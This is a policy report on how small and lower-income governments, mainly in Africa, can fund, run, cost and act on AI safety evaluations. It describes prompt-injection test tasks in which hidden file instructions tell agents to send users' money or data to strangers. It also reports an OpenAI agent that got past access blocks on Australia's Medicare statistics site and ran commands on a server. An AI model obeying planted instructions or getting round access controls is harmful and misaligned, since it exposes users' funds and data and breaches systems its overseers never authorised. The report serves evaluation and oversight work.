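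The toolkit deserves the most scrutiny because Google helped pay for it, and some of the authorities that regulate Google will learn from it. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws, and the authorities that enforce them are among the few African bodies that can already make demands of a technology company. A company that pays for a regulator's training can influence the regulator by choosing the subjects, though the material may be excellent and the authorities might otherwise have had no training. Meta also has a clear interest in aligned rules, since a company that operates in many countries saves money when they share one set. Small countries can benefit from shared rules too, as they have from joint reviews of medicines.

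Drug companies also pay the regulators that oversee them, but in a scheme such as ZaZiBoNa every applicant has to pay, whether or not the regulator approves the product, while a company that gives a grant can decide not to renew it.

Suppose a testing unit has ten staff and a budget of $500,000, including a yearly grant of $100,000 from an AI developer. In April, two months before the grant is due for renewal, the unit finds that the developer's chatbot recommends dangerous doses in Hausa. Even if the company says nothing, the unit's director knows that publishing in May could mean losing the grant and two jobs, and may decide to repeat the tests and publish in July. Nurses would keep using the chatbot during the delay. Similarly, in medicine, trials funded by a drug's manufacturer tend to report better results for that drug than independent trials do.

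The Global Center has good answers to this concern. Public funders pay for most of the Index, and local experts in each country collect its evidence, which the center planned to publish so that outsiders could check it. The center's annual report names the work that Google and Meta commissioned. Its conclusions also don't especially favor developers, since Adams has called for enforceable obligations and independent oversight. But the safeguards have gaps. The annual report lists Google and Meta among the center's partners but not its funders, and the center's international advisory board, which should help protect its independence, includes a vice president of SAS, which sells AI software.

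There is no sign that any company changed what the center wrote, and a think tank that studies government policy can probably manage these conflicts by disclosing them. Disclosure would not be enough for a body that grades a developer's products, because readers could see the conflict without knowing whether it had delayed or softened a result. Such a body should refuse money from any company it tests and pay for its own access to the models, which was a small item in the earlier budget. Developers could still contribute through a shared fund that they do not control, with payments fixed for several years in advance.

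Government offices can have a similar conflict without receiving a grant. Thigo, who represents Kenya in the International Network, also met Anthropic's chief executive to discuss using the company's models in Kenya, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*. Attracting technology companies is a normal part of the envoy's job, but an official who is seeking a company's investment is badly placed to announce that its chatbot failed a safety test. Kenya could avoid much of this conflict by putting its planned institute outside the envoy's office and letting its director publish results without the envoy's approval.

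## What should a small national team test, and how well can it do so?

The staff of the Kenyan government's planned institute will have to decide what to test first. They can draw on three rounds of joint tests that members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run since November 2024. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second round, which covered ten languages, including Kiswahili. Reviewers who knew the languages found errors in the LLM judges' grades, especially in languages with less training text, such as Telugu and Farsi. Kenya helped write and grade the test in the third round, the largest so far.

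### The third joint exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how eight countries and the European Commission tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks such as sending a payment. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking.

For the fraud and leak tests, the participants gathered 156 tasks, mostly from public test sets, and gave the agents simulated tools to prevent real damage. In some tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request is innocent, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest are ordinary requests that need some care, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password.

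Two models acted as agents. Model A is large and has private weights, while Model B is smaller and anyone can download it. Two other LLMs, C and D, graded the agents' work, as did human annotators. The organizers kept the LLMs' grades off the main grading sheet to avoid influencing the annotators.

Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. Its team also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, then graded the transcripts and analysed the results for that language. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone in all nine languages on its Moonshot software and sent out grading guides with built-in calculators, so Kenya could take part without renting computers or paying for access to the models.

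### What the Kiswahili results can and cannot support

The Kenyan annotators passed the two agents on 35.26 percent of the Kiswahili tasks overall. Model A passed 79 of its 156 tasks and Model B passed 31.

| Tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 156 in Kiswahili | 50.64% | 19.87% |
| All 156 in English | 57.1% | 24.4% |
| Kiswahili: user asks for something harmful (93) | 33% | 13% |
| Kiswahili: innocent request, hidden instruction (38) | 79% | 32% |
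| Kiswahili: ordinary request that needs care (25) | 72% | 28% |

Annotators failed an agent if it did harm, refused an innocent request or could not get a tool to work. The total also depends on the mix of tasks, and most of the users in this set were malicious. If 90 percent of requests from a clinic's staff were ordinary and the other two types made up 5 percent each, the same answers would give Model A about 70 percent. Whatever the total, a health ministry would worry about the task Model A failed by agreeing to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking or whether the patients had consented.

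Both models scored lower in Kiswahili than in English, but that does not establish that they are less safe in Kiswahili. Model A's gap is 6.5 points, and with 156 tasks in each language, its 95 percent interval runs from about −5 to 18 points, so the model could be much less safe in Kiswahili or even slightly safer. Model A's 31-point lead over Model B in Kiswahili is much more certain, with an interval of about 21 to 41 points. Agents passed 32 percent of the fraud tasks and 38 percent of the leak tasks. Chance alone could easily produce that gap, so it is weak evidence for the Kenyan team's suggestion that agents find fraud harder to recognize than leaks.

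These intervals also leave out some sources of error. The reported scores come from a single run, and a translation mistake could make a tool fail in one language and work in another. Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions in Kiswahili, but according to the Japanese team's figures it passed only four of them in English and three in Japanese. The Canadian team saw a weaker version of this pattern in Farsi and suspected that the models were bad at following hidden Farsi instructions. They expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Annotators in different countries may also have graded the same behaviour differently. For these reasons, a ministry would be unwise to treat Model A's perfect Kiswahili score as proof of safety.

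The LLM judges did badly in Kiswahili. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that they disagreed with the Kenyan annotators in 39.6 percent of cases, compared with averages across all the languages of about 23 percent for Model C and 28 percent for Model D. With only two possible grades, a judge that tossed a coin would disagree half the time, and one that failed every transcript would have disagreed in about 35 percent of cases, less often than either model. Model D's developer says it supports only English, which may explain part of the disagreement. Human error may explain some too, since annotators argued over borderline cases such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

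The participants did not name the models they tested because they wanted to improve their methods, so a Kenyan ministry can't use these scores to choose a product. It can reuse the Kiswahili tasks and tools if it can get copies, and it now has good reason to check an LLM judge in Kiswahili before trusting it.

### How many tasks are enough?

Model A's 79 passes in 156 tasks have a 95 percent interval of about 43 to 58 percent.

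Comparing two models, or two versions of the same model, takes many more tasks, because both scores are uncertain. A common rule of thumb gives the number of tasks for each model:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected pass rate and d is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the team an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a five-point difference when pass rates are near 50 percent takes 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 tasks per model, which is ten times as many as the joint exercise used.

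| Smallest difference to detect | Tasks needed for each model |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 |
| 16 points | 153 |
| 10 points | 392 |
| 5 points | 1,568 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |

A set of 156 tasks can reliably detect a difference of about 16 points. That is enough to tell Model A from Model B, but not to tell whether an update has made a chatbot slightly worse.

A team can reduce these numbers by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. If the two models get different grades on only 20 percent of the tasks, the team can detect a five-point difference with about 625 shared tasks. Running the same tasks several times also helps, but ten runs of 156 tasks give a less precise result than one run of 1,560 different tasks. Repetition averages out random variation in the answers, but it doesn't correct for a set of tasks that happens to be unusually hard.

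### What would a test cost?

Suppose a national team repeated the Kiswahili fraud and leak test itself, with two models and two LLM judges. The calculation below assumes that:

- the models cost $5 per million tokens (pieces of words) that they read and $25 per million that they write, a plausible price for a leading commercial model;
- an agent reads 60,000 tokens and writes 4,000 on each task, because it rereads its own work at every step;
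- a judge reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500 for each transcript;
- everyone on the team costs $15 an hour, which matches the $30,000 salaries in the earlier budget.

| Item | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running two agents | 312 transcripts at $0.40 | $125 |
| Two LLM judges | 624 gradings at about $0.06 | $39 |
| Translating 156 tasks | 20 minutes each | $780 |
| Translating and testing 132 tools | 30 minutes each | $990 |
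| Human grading by two people | 15 minutes per transcript each | $2,340 |
| An engineer to set up and check the test | Four weeks | $2,400 |
| Total | | $6,674 |

The models account for about 2.5 percent of the total cost. Even if they cost ten times as much, labour would still make up most of the total. Testing a chatbot that only answers questions would cost even less. Writing 400 questions in Hausa at 15 minutes each and having two people each spend three minutes grading every answer would take about 140 hours, or $2,100 at $15 an hour, plus a few dollars for the model. Clinicians' time would probably cost more.

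An LLM judge could save much of the human grading if it were accurate. Suppose a team has 1,570 transcripts from one model and can afford to have people grade 400 of them. The human grades alone give a margin of error of about ±4.9 points. The team could also have the judge grade all 1,570 and use the 400 human grades to correct the judge's average. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a method of this kind, called prediction-powered inference. If the judge disagrees with people 10 percent of the time, the margin shrinks to about ±3.6 points. At the 40 percent disagreement found in Kiswahili, the margin grows to about ±5.9 points, so the team would do better to ignore the judge. A more refined version of the method gives a poor judge less weight, but the team would still gain almost nothing from using it.

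The free testing tools Moonshot and Inspect come with many public benchmarks installed, so a new team can practise on those before writing its own questions. Both let a team swap one model for another without rewriting the test, which saves time when a developer releases a new version. The Network advises keeping complete logs and recording the provider, the model version and every setting. Without those records, a team that sees a score drop can't tell whether the model changed or somebody edited the instructions.

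The French institute INESIA also advises teams with little money to start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something, according to the AI Security Institute. Light tests are much better at rejecting a bad product than at approving a good one. Suppose a nurse writes 30 questions about doses in an afternoon and the chatbot gives six dangerous answers. If the ministry would accept an error rate of 2 percent, it can reject the chatbot without further tests, because a chatbot with that error rate would make six or more errors in 30 questions less than once in 10,000 tries. But 30 answers without an error would not be enough to approve it, because they are consistent with any error rate up to about 10 percent. Even 156 answers without an error rule out only rates above about 2 percent.

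In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, the security company Irregular describes a similar standard from a 2026 *Science* paper to which it contributed. Under this standard, an evaluation should tell its users something meaningful about the risk, no less burdensome test should work equally well, and the information should be worth the cost. The nurse's 30 questions plainly meet all three conditions.

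### Present harms or severe risks?

Advice on running a test well doesn't settle which risk to test for. In early 2026 the AI Security Institute listed what evaluators should prioritize as one of the questions that Network members had not resolved. African researchers have also taken up this question, and two recent pieces give quite different answers.

Liz Orembo works for Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she accepts that frontier models may help people make weapons or may escape human control. But she argues that safety institutes concentrate on what models can do and neglect what happens when particular institutions use them. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans, digital identity systems that citizens cannot refuse, welfare systems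 with no appeal, and medical translation into languages that nobody tested. She cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". She also points out that many safety rules assume a country has working courts, strong data protection authorities and an active press to give published warnings consequences.

The best case for testing for severe risks is *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine researchers, several of them at Nairobi's ILINA Program. It defines a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5 percent of its GDP. It argues that tests designed in rich countries may miss ways such harm could happen in Africa, where infrastructure is often fragile and one failure can set off others. Two of the nine,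 Stephanie Kasaon and Michael Michie, also contributed to the joint exercise, and the paper lists both under organizations outside government. So some of the Kenyans with testing experience probably work outside government, and a new institute would have to recruit them.

Their taxonomy covers risks that arise where a hazard, a vulnerability and exposure to the hazard coincide. For a clinic chatbot, the hazard could be an update that changes its advice on doses, the vulnerability could be a shortage of pharmacists to catch mistakes, and the exposure could be the number of clinics using it. To count, a risk must also be one where frontier AI is necessary to magnify an existing danger and the harm comes quickly enough to overwhelm the normal response.

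These definitions explain much of the disagreement. Being shut out of credit for ten years can ruin a family, but it would not count as a severe risk because it isn't sudden. The 66 deaths in The Gambia's syrup poisonings would not count either if an AI system had caused them. A health ministry that tested only for severe risks could therefore miss the disasters it is most likely to face.

The economic threshold is the strongest part of the severe-risk case. Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophic or severe harm partly as damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which is more than most African countries produce in a year. A country with a $20 billion economy would reach the 5 percent threshold at $1 billion in damage. A developer could honestly report that its model poses no catastrophic risk by its own definition even if the model could cause a national disaster there.

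A ministry can use the taxonomy to identify what might go wrong, but not to estimate how likely each failure is. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that kills 5,000 people means five expected deaths a year, while a one-in-100,000 chance means one every 20 years. The right priority could depend entirely on which probability is correct, and no small team can measure that. Ireri and colleagues also conclude that Africa is more likely to reveal failures that could happen anywhere than to produce its own kinds of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its users never intended. This is a reason for African teams to supply tasks and languages to the large institutes rather than build their own misalignment tests.

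Orembo's argument is weak in a different way, because she gives convincing examples but doesn't estimate how many people each harm affects. Different harms also take different skills to test for. A team that knows how to test language models could check medical translation next month. To find out whether a credit score excludes market traders, it would need the lender's decisions and repayment records, and probably a legal right to demand them. In the Latin American audit of a system that scored children for risk, the auditors had the data but still could not publish their findings. "Present harms first" is therefore good advice for a government, but it includes much work that a model-testing unit can't do alone.

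A small team can choose between tests by asking whether anyone else will run them and whether the government could act on the results. Tests of medical advice in Hausa or Kiswahili do well on both criteria, because foreign institutes have little reason to run them and the ministry can refuse to buy the product. Tests for weapons knowledge do badly on both. Present harms in systems the government is buying should come first, though a country would be unwise to ignore severe risks altogether. For example, if every clinic uses the same model, one bad update reaches all of them on the same day, and foreign testers will not know how few pharmacists are available to catch the errors.

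Ireri and colleagues discuss several ways to work through such cases, including scenario planning, in which people describe how an event might unfold, and structured questioning of experts. These methods depend far more on engineers from hospitals and the power grid than on computers. A four-person unit might reasonably spend one working day in ten on this work and use what it learns to choose a few tests each year. That share is a guess, and a country whose power grid already depends on AI should spend more time.

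### What lies beyond a small team

Testing whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons requires experts and secure premises, and a careless team could leak correct answers that would help someone make them. Few lower-income countries would gain much from running such tests themselves when they can rely on others' evaluations.

Hacking tests are less sensitive but much more expensive. In the third joint exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt had used its full allowance, testing one model would have taken almost three billion tokens, or about $15,000 at $5 per million. The organizers repeated the tests with different settings and found that success almost stopped rising before one million tokens, and that more than five attempts reduced uncertainty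 only slightly. Using those limits would have cut the maximum cost to about $3,000. But the two models were fairly weak at these tasks, and a stronger model might make good use of a larger allowance, a problem the British institute has warned about with low-budget tests.

A keyword search also found signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file, in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. The report's analysis and summary disagree about which model did worse when testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes answers more varied. The analysis names Model E, but the summary names Model F. A group of national institutes made this mistake, so a team of four needs a second person to read its reports.

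Very long tasks are the hardest to test. METR, an American nonprofit, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Testing is difficult partly because testers are running out of hard tasks. As early as January, METR (2026) said that its updated set had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do.

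Someone has to build longer tasks and pay skilled people to attempt them, so that testers know how long each one takes. If a national team built 30 tasks of 27 hours each and had three people attempt each one, the attempts would take 2,430 hours, more than a year's work for one person. If the trend held for that year, the time horizon would grow roughly tenfold, to about 270 hours, and the tasks would become too short to find the model's limits before the team finished timing them.

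Another problem is that only experts can grade tasks without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A ministry would need senior specialists to do this grading, whom it finds hardest to keep.

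Even METR's measurements leave a lot of room for error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed its data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. The time horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human timings could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 27 hours might mean anything from about 12 to 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that models have about as much trouble with a two-minute task as with a 30-minute one, but that tasks get steadily harder for them beyond 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours. An official who reads that a model's time horizon has doubled should ask what it was before.

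A small team can still help analyse tests it could not run itself. In the hacking tests, Kenya, Canada and South Korea joined the analysis after others had paid for the runs. Part of that work was reading transcripts to see where the agents had given up, made up tools that did not exist or run into a broken test. This reading takes patience and some technical training, but not a large computing budget, and it lets evaluators practise on tests their own government could not afford.

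## How can a government get access to models and act on what it finds?

In the third joint exercise, Kenyan annotators saw Model A agree to share patient records without checking who was asking, but they had no power to make its developer respond. Even excellent testing can produce reports that nobody has to answer. To avoid this, a government needs access to the relevant model and some power over the company that makes or sells it.

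### Five levels of access

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | Governments that have it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the finished product answers, including its filters and instructions | Any government in a country where the product is on sale |
| A developer interface | How one dated version behaves over thousands of questions | The same, unless the developer or its home government cuts off access |
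| Downloadable weights | How the model works inside, and what it does once someone strips out its safeguards | All, but only for models whose developers publish the weights |
| A closed model without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | Mainly the United States and Britain |
| An unreleased model | What risks it poses before the public can use it | The United States, and Britain again since October |

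A health ministry can learn most of what it needs about a clinic chatbot from the first two levels. Tests for severe risks need more access, because when a model refuses to help break into a network, the tester can't tell whether it has the skill to do so. Developers therefore sometimes give testers a version with the safeguards turned off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the British institute's tests of such versions on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models found a way through what the institute calls its hardest test of this kind.

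The American testing body, CAISI, has the widest access. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with safeguards removed or reduced, and it can test in classified settings. A presidential order of June 2026 added a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

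This kind of access can get faults fixed quickly. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker impersonate a user. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. The British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It had versions of the models that refused nothing, and it could read the reasoning of the system that monitored them.

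Britain's access has turned out to be fragile. In early September 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, although comparable American organizations received it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic withheld a second model later that month. The company gave no reason at first. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the White House had ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British officials. It reversed the order in October after Britain's AI minister lobbied against it. Britain's access was interrupted even though the two countries' institutes had signed a formal partnership in April 2024, the first of its kind, that promised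 joint exercises and shared test data, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

American evaluation results, which could help governments without their own access to models, are becoming harder to get. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on the models it reviews while the administration carries out the June order. The administration has also declined to publish its framework for AI security, and Semafor reports that organizations on both the left and the right have asked for its release.

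### What Australia did not know

A government with access to a model may still learn late about what it does. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines ran into access blocks on the statistics site of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent got around the blocks, entered non-public areas and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database. Without logging in, it used the site's public reporting page to send commands that the server ran. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that the prime minister said no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

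OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws largely on the Guardian's reporting, gives a detailed timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the site |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the intrusion while reviewing earlier training and testing |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
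| 11 September | Staff, who check the inbox once a day, read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

Australia was better placed than almost any lower-income country. It had an AI safety institute, a seat on the International Network, and an agreement with Anthropic that covered joint safety evaluations (Digital Watch, *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation*). By early June its government also had access to Mythos Preview, the hacking model that Anthropic had kept from the public, according to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a post on an Australian member of parliament's website. But an agreement with Anthropic does not bind OpenAI, and testing one company's model can't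 show what another company's agent is doing on the open internet. The acting prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach.

About 58 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI noticed anything, and about 26 more while it investigated. A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have brought the news around 18 August, more than three weeks sooner. But only better monitoring by OpenAI or by the agency that ran the server could have shortened the first 58 days. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings earlier.

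The delay after the email arrived was much shorter, but it is the part that would be cheapest for a poor country to fix. A government can publish one address for reporting AI incidents, keep someone on duty to read the messages, and write down whom that person must call. A ministry without such an address might have lost the email.

### Law

Outside the developers' own countries, the European Union has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. These powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

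The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these evaluations. The Commission can ask for as much access as an evaluation needs, up to the weights, the source code and everything the company's own employees can see. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. That power would be useful to a ministry that has to send its secret Hausa questions through a developer's computers. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it finishes its case, if it has initial evidence that the company broke the law.

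Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate a model only to judge whether the company complied, when the information it already has is not enough, or to investigate serious risks at the level of the EU. A fault that harms only patients in Nigeria would not obviously qualify. The law's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they go on the market, so the agent that entered the Medicare site might have fallen outside it. The Commission may rarely use its harsher powers, since its guidance describes talks with companies as its "first tool of choice".

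Lower-income countries have passed few laws of this kind. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on those used in areas such as health and credit. Kenya was still working towards an AI policy in September 2026, according to *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026). The Global Index on Responsible AI found that most African policies on AI have no legal force.

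Copying the European law would not give a small country the same power over developers. If a developer earned $2 million a year in the country and the government could in practice collect fines only from that income, a 3 percent fine would come to $60,000. The company might prefer to pay it or leave the market rather than comply. A narrower law could do more by requiring anyone who sells AI for use in clinics to report serious failures within a fixed time and to give the health ministry's testers access to the exact version on sale. Some governments may not need a new law, because a regulator that licenses medical devices may be able to treat the chatbot as one. Data protection authorities, which many African countries have, can also demand answers when a product handles patients' records.

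### Public purchasing

A ministry that buys a chatbot can write its tests into the contract without waiting for parliament. Suppose it has 400 secret questions in Hausa and will tolerate dangerous answers at most 2 percent of the time. To keep the chance of approving a chatbot that exceeds this rate to 5 percent or less, it can allow no more than three dangerous answers on the test. A chatbot that gives dangerous answers exactly 2 percent of the time would average eight of them and would pass only about 4 percent of the time.

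This rule rejects some good products. A chatbot that errs 0.5 percent of the time would pass in 86 percent of tests, but one that errs 1 percent of the time, which the ministry would happily use, would fail more often than it passed. The vendor will reasonably ask for a second attempt, but if the ministry agrees and writes 400 new questions, the chance of approving a chatbot at the 2 percent limit roughly doubles to 8 percent. A larger set of questions is fairer to both sides, and the ministry should set the number of questions and the pass mark before it sees any results.

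The contract also has to cover what happens after the purchase. It can name the model version, require notice before any change, and let the ministry repeat the test and stop paying if the new version fails. It can set a deadline for reporting dangerous answers. It should also include the right to publish results, which the auditors of the Latin American child-risk system lacked.

The US government has shown how much pressure a government can put on AI companies as a buyer, though its aim was not to get models tested. A June 2026 national security directive required American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The trade publication TechTarget suggests that the "voluntary" review of new models may also be an unofficial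 requirement for companies with government contracts.

A lower-income country has far less money to spend. A frontier developer may not notice the loss of a $200,000 contract, but the local vendor that builds the chatbot on the developer's model certainly would. A ministry therefore has leverage mainly over the vendor, which can often switch to another model if the developer won't cooperate. The ministry has less leverage when the product is free, because there is no payment to withhold and a minister who has publicly accepted donated software and training may find it awkward to announce that the software failed.

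### What Kenya agreed with Anthropic

Kenya and Anthropic signed their joint declaration in New York on 22 September 2026. The full text does not appear to be public. Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026) says the declaration covers skills, research, public-sector uses, "AI safety and evaluation", and local applications in education and health. Kenyan law will govern any government data that future programs use. The article does not mention a right for Kenya to test models, access to unreleased versions, or a duty for Anthropic to report incidents.

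The choice of signatories may indicate the declaration's purpose. Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, whose job is to get the company's models into useful service, signed for the company, and Kenya's foreign affairs department signed for the government. Diarra (2026) reports in *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet* that neither this declaration nor another that Kenya signed the day before commits any money.

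Kenya can still build on the declaration, because it lets ministries and agencies negotiate their own programs. The health ministry could ask for a dated version of the model that stays available for a year, free access for its testers, a named safety contact at Anthropic and a two-day deadline for reporting dangerous answers. Anthropic might agree to all four, since none would expose its secrets. Asking would be much easier before the model is in hundreds of clinics.

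Anthropic's agreements with richer countries go further on testing than its agreement with Rwanda. Australia's covers joint evaluations and shared information about what the models can do, and Singapore's covers AI safety and model evaluation, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*. Rwanda's, as Anthropic describes it, centres on training, technical support and better public services. Australia and Singapore have AI safety institutes that can run a joint evaluation, and Rwanda does not. A country with even four competent testers probably has a better chance of getting evaluation terms, because it can offer something in return, such as graded answers in a language the company cannot check.

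These agreements depend on the goodwill of the US government as well as the developer. The June 2026 export directive on Anthropic's top models applied even to foreign nationals working for the company in the United States, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, the model on general sale, in July, but until then an agreement with Anthropic could not have kept a Kenyan clinic's service running. Any contract for an important service should name a second model, preferably one the ministry can download, and the team should test both.

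### Bargaining as a region

Indonesia won better terms on flu vaccines partly because it held viruses that nobody else could supply. No single African health ministry has comparable leverage over AI developers, but several together could offer them one market and one set of tests.

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a Brookings brief by Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), makes the most specific proposal. It builds on the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, set up in 2025. The council would first convene a temporary working group of existing African experts to draft a common position and speak for the region at international meetings. It would then create a permanent task force to check deployed models against safety standards, study how risks might appear in particular countries and help governments build their own teams.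 Wiaterek and colleagues argue that a shared body would cost less than many national ones and could start sooner, because even the first steps of a national plan often take 12 months or more.

There is a strong case for pooling experts, since few countries can hire enough of them. The proposal does less to provide the authority to act on what they find. The council's main purpose is to develop the AI industry, and Wiaterek and colleagues expect it to avoid positions that favour heavy regulation. A task force under the council could report that a chatbot is dangerous, but someone else would have to stop its sale. ZaZiBoNa, the southern African scheme for reviewing medicines, offers one answer. Its members assess a product together, and each national regulator then makes its own decision.

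A body that needs a treaty would also take too long to set up. The African Medicines Agency took six years to go from treaty to first operations. At Tarassenko's estimate of three generations a year, that is 18 generations of frontier models. At a Nairobi summit in May 2026, African leaders adopted a "third path" for AI, a broad political commitment meant to reduce dependence on a few technology powers, according to People Daily's *Forward Summit declaration*. Four or five health ministries could act on that commitment much sooner than a treaty body could, by using the same Hausa and Kiswahili questions and the same contract terms. Vendors that want to sell to all of them would have a reason to take part, because they would prepare for one test instead of several.

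The 2024 AI governance guide from ASEAN, Southeast Asia's association of states, is voluntary, but Singapore already has testing software, an agreement with Anthropic and experience of running tests for other countries. If it ran test questions in Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese for its neighbours, they could get results without negotiating access to models themselves, though they would depend on Singapore's willingness to share them.

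### Models that nobody can recall

A government doesn't need permission to test a model whose weights are public. A team in Nairobi can study the same file as one in London, and no foreign directive can take away its copy.

The same openness takes away a regulator's strongest tool, the recall. When WHO identified the poisonous syrups in The Gambia, volunteers could go from house to house and collect the bottles, but nobody can collect every copy of a file. If a team finds that a downloadable model gives dangerous doses, the developer can correct the next version, but the old one will stay on clinic computers until someone replaces it. The developer also cannot restore safeguards that a user has removed. A government can still control what its own clinics install, what vendors sell as a medical product, and sometimes which companies host the model.

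Governments without special access can also use downloadable models to forecast roughly when a hacking skill will become available to anyone. GPT-6 Astra, which broke into the British institute's hardest simulated network, came out in September 2026. If the best downloadable models still trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, one of similar skill could come out between January and April 2027, and anyone could remove its safeguards. The gap may differ on this test. Still, a health ministry with no access to unreleased models can read the published result and get its hospitals to update their software and test their backups before such a model comes out.

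### Why developers limit access, and what might change their minds

Developers have some good reasons to limit access to their models, and the first is the risk of theft. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Each additional place that holds the weights gives thieves another target. But most evaluators don't need the weights, because they can send questions to a model that stays on the developer's computers. A thief who broke into the evaluators' office would find only questions and answers.

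Misuse by someone with a tester's login is harder to rule out, especially if the model has no safeguards. In spring 2026, Anthropic investigated reports that unauthorized people had gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's portal. A developer may reasonably doubt that a new four-person unit could protect its accounts better than the contractor did.

Giving governments access also takes staff time and can delay a release. If 30 governments each needed a month of one engineer's help with every new model, a company that released three models a year would need 90 engineer-months a year. Developers also have a less admirable reason to resist, since outside testers may find embarrassing faults just before a launch.

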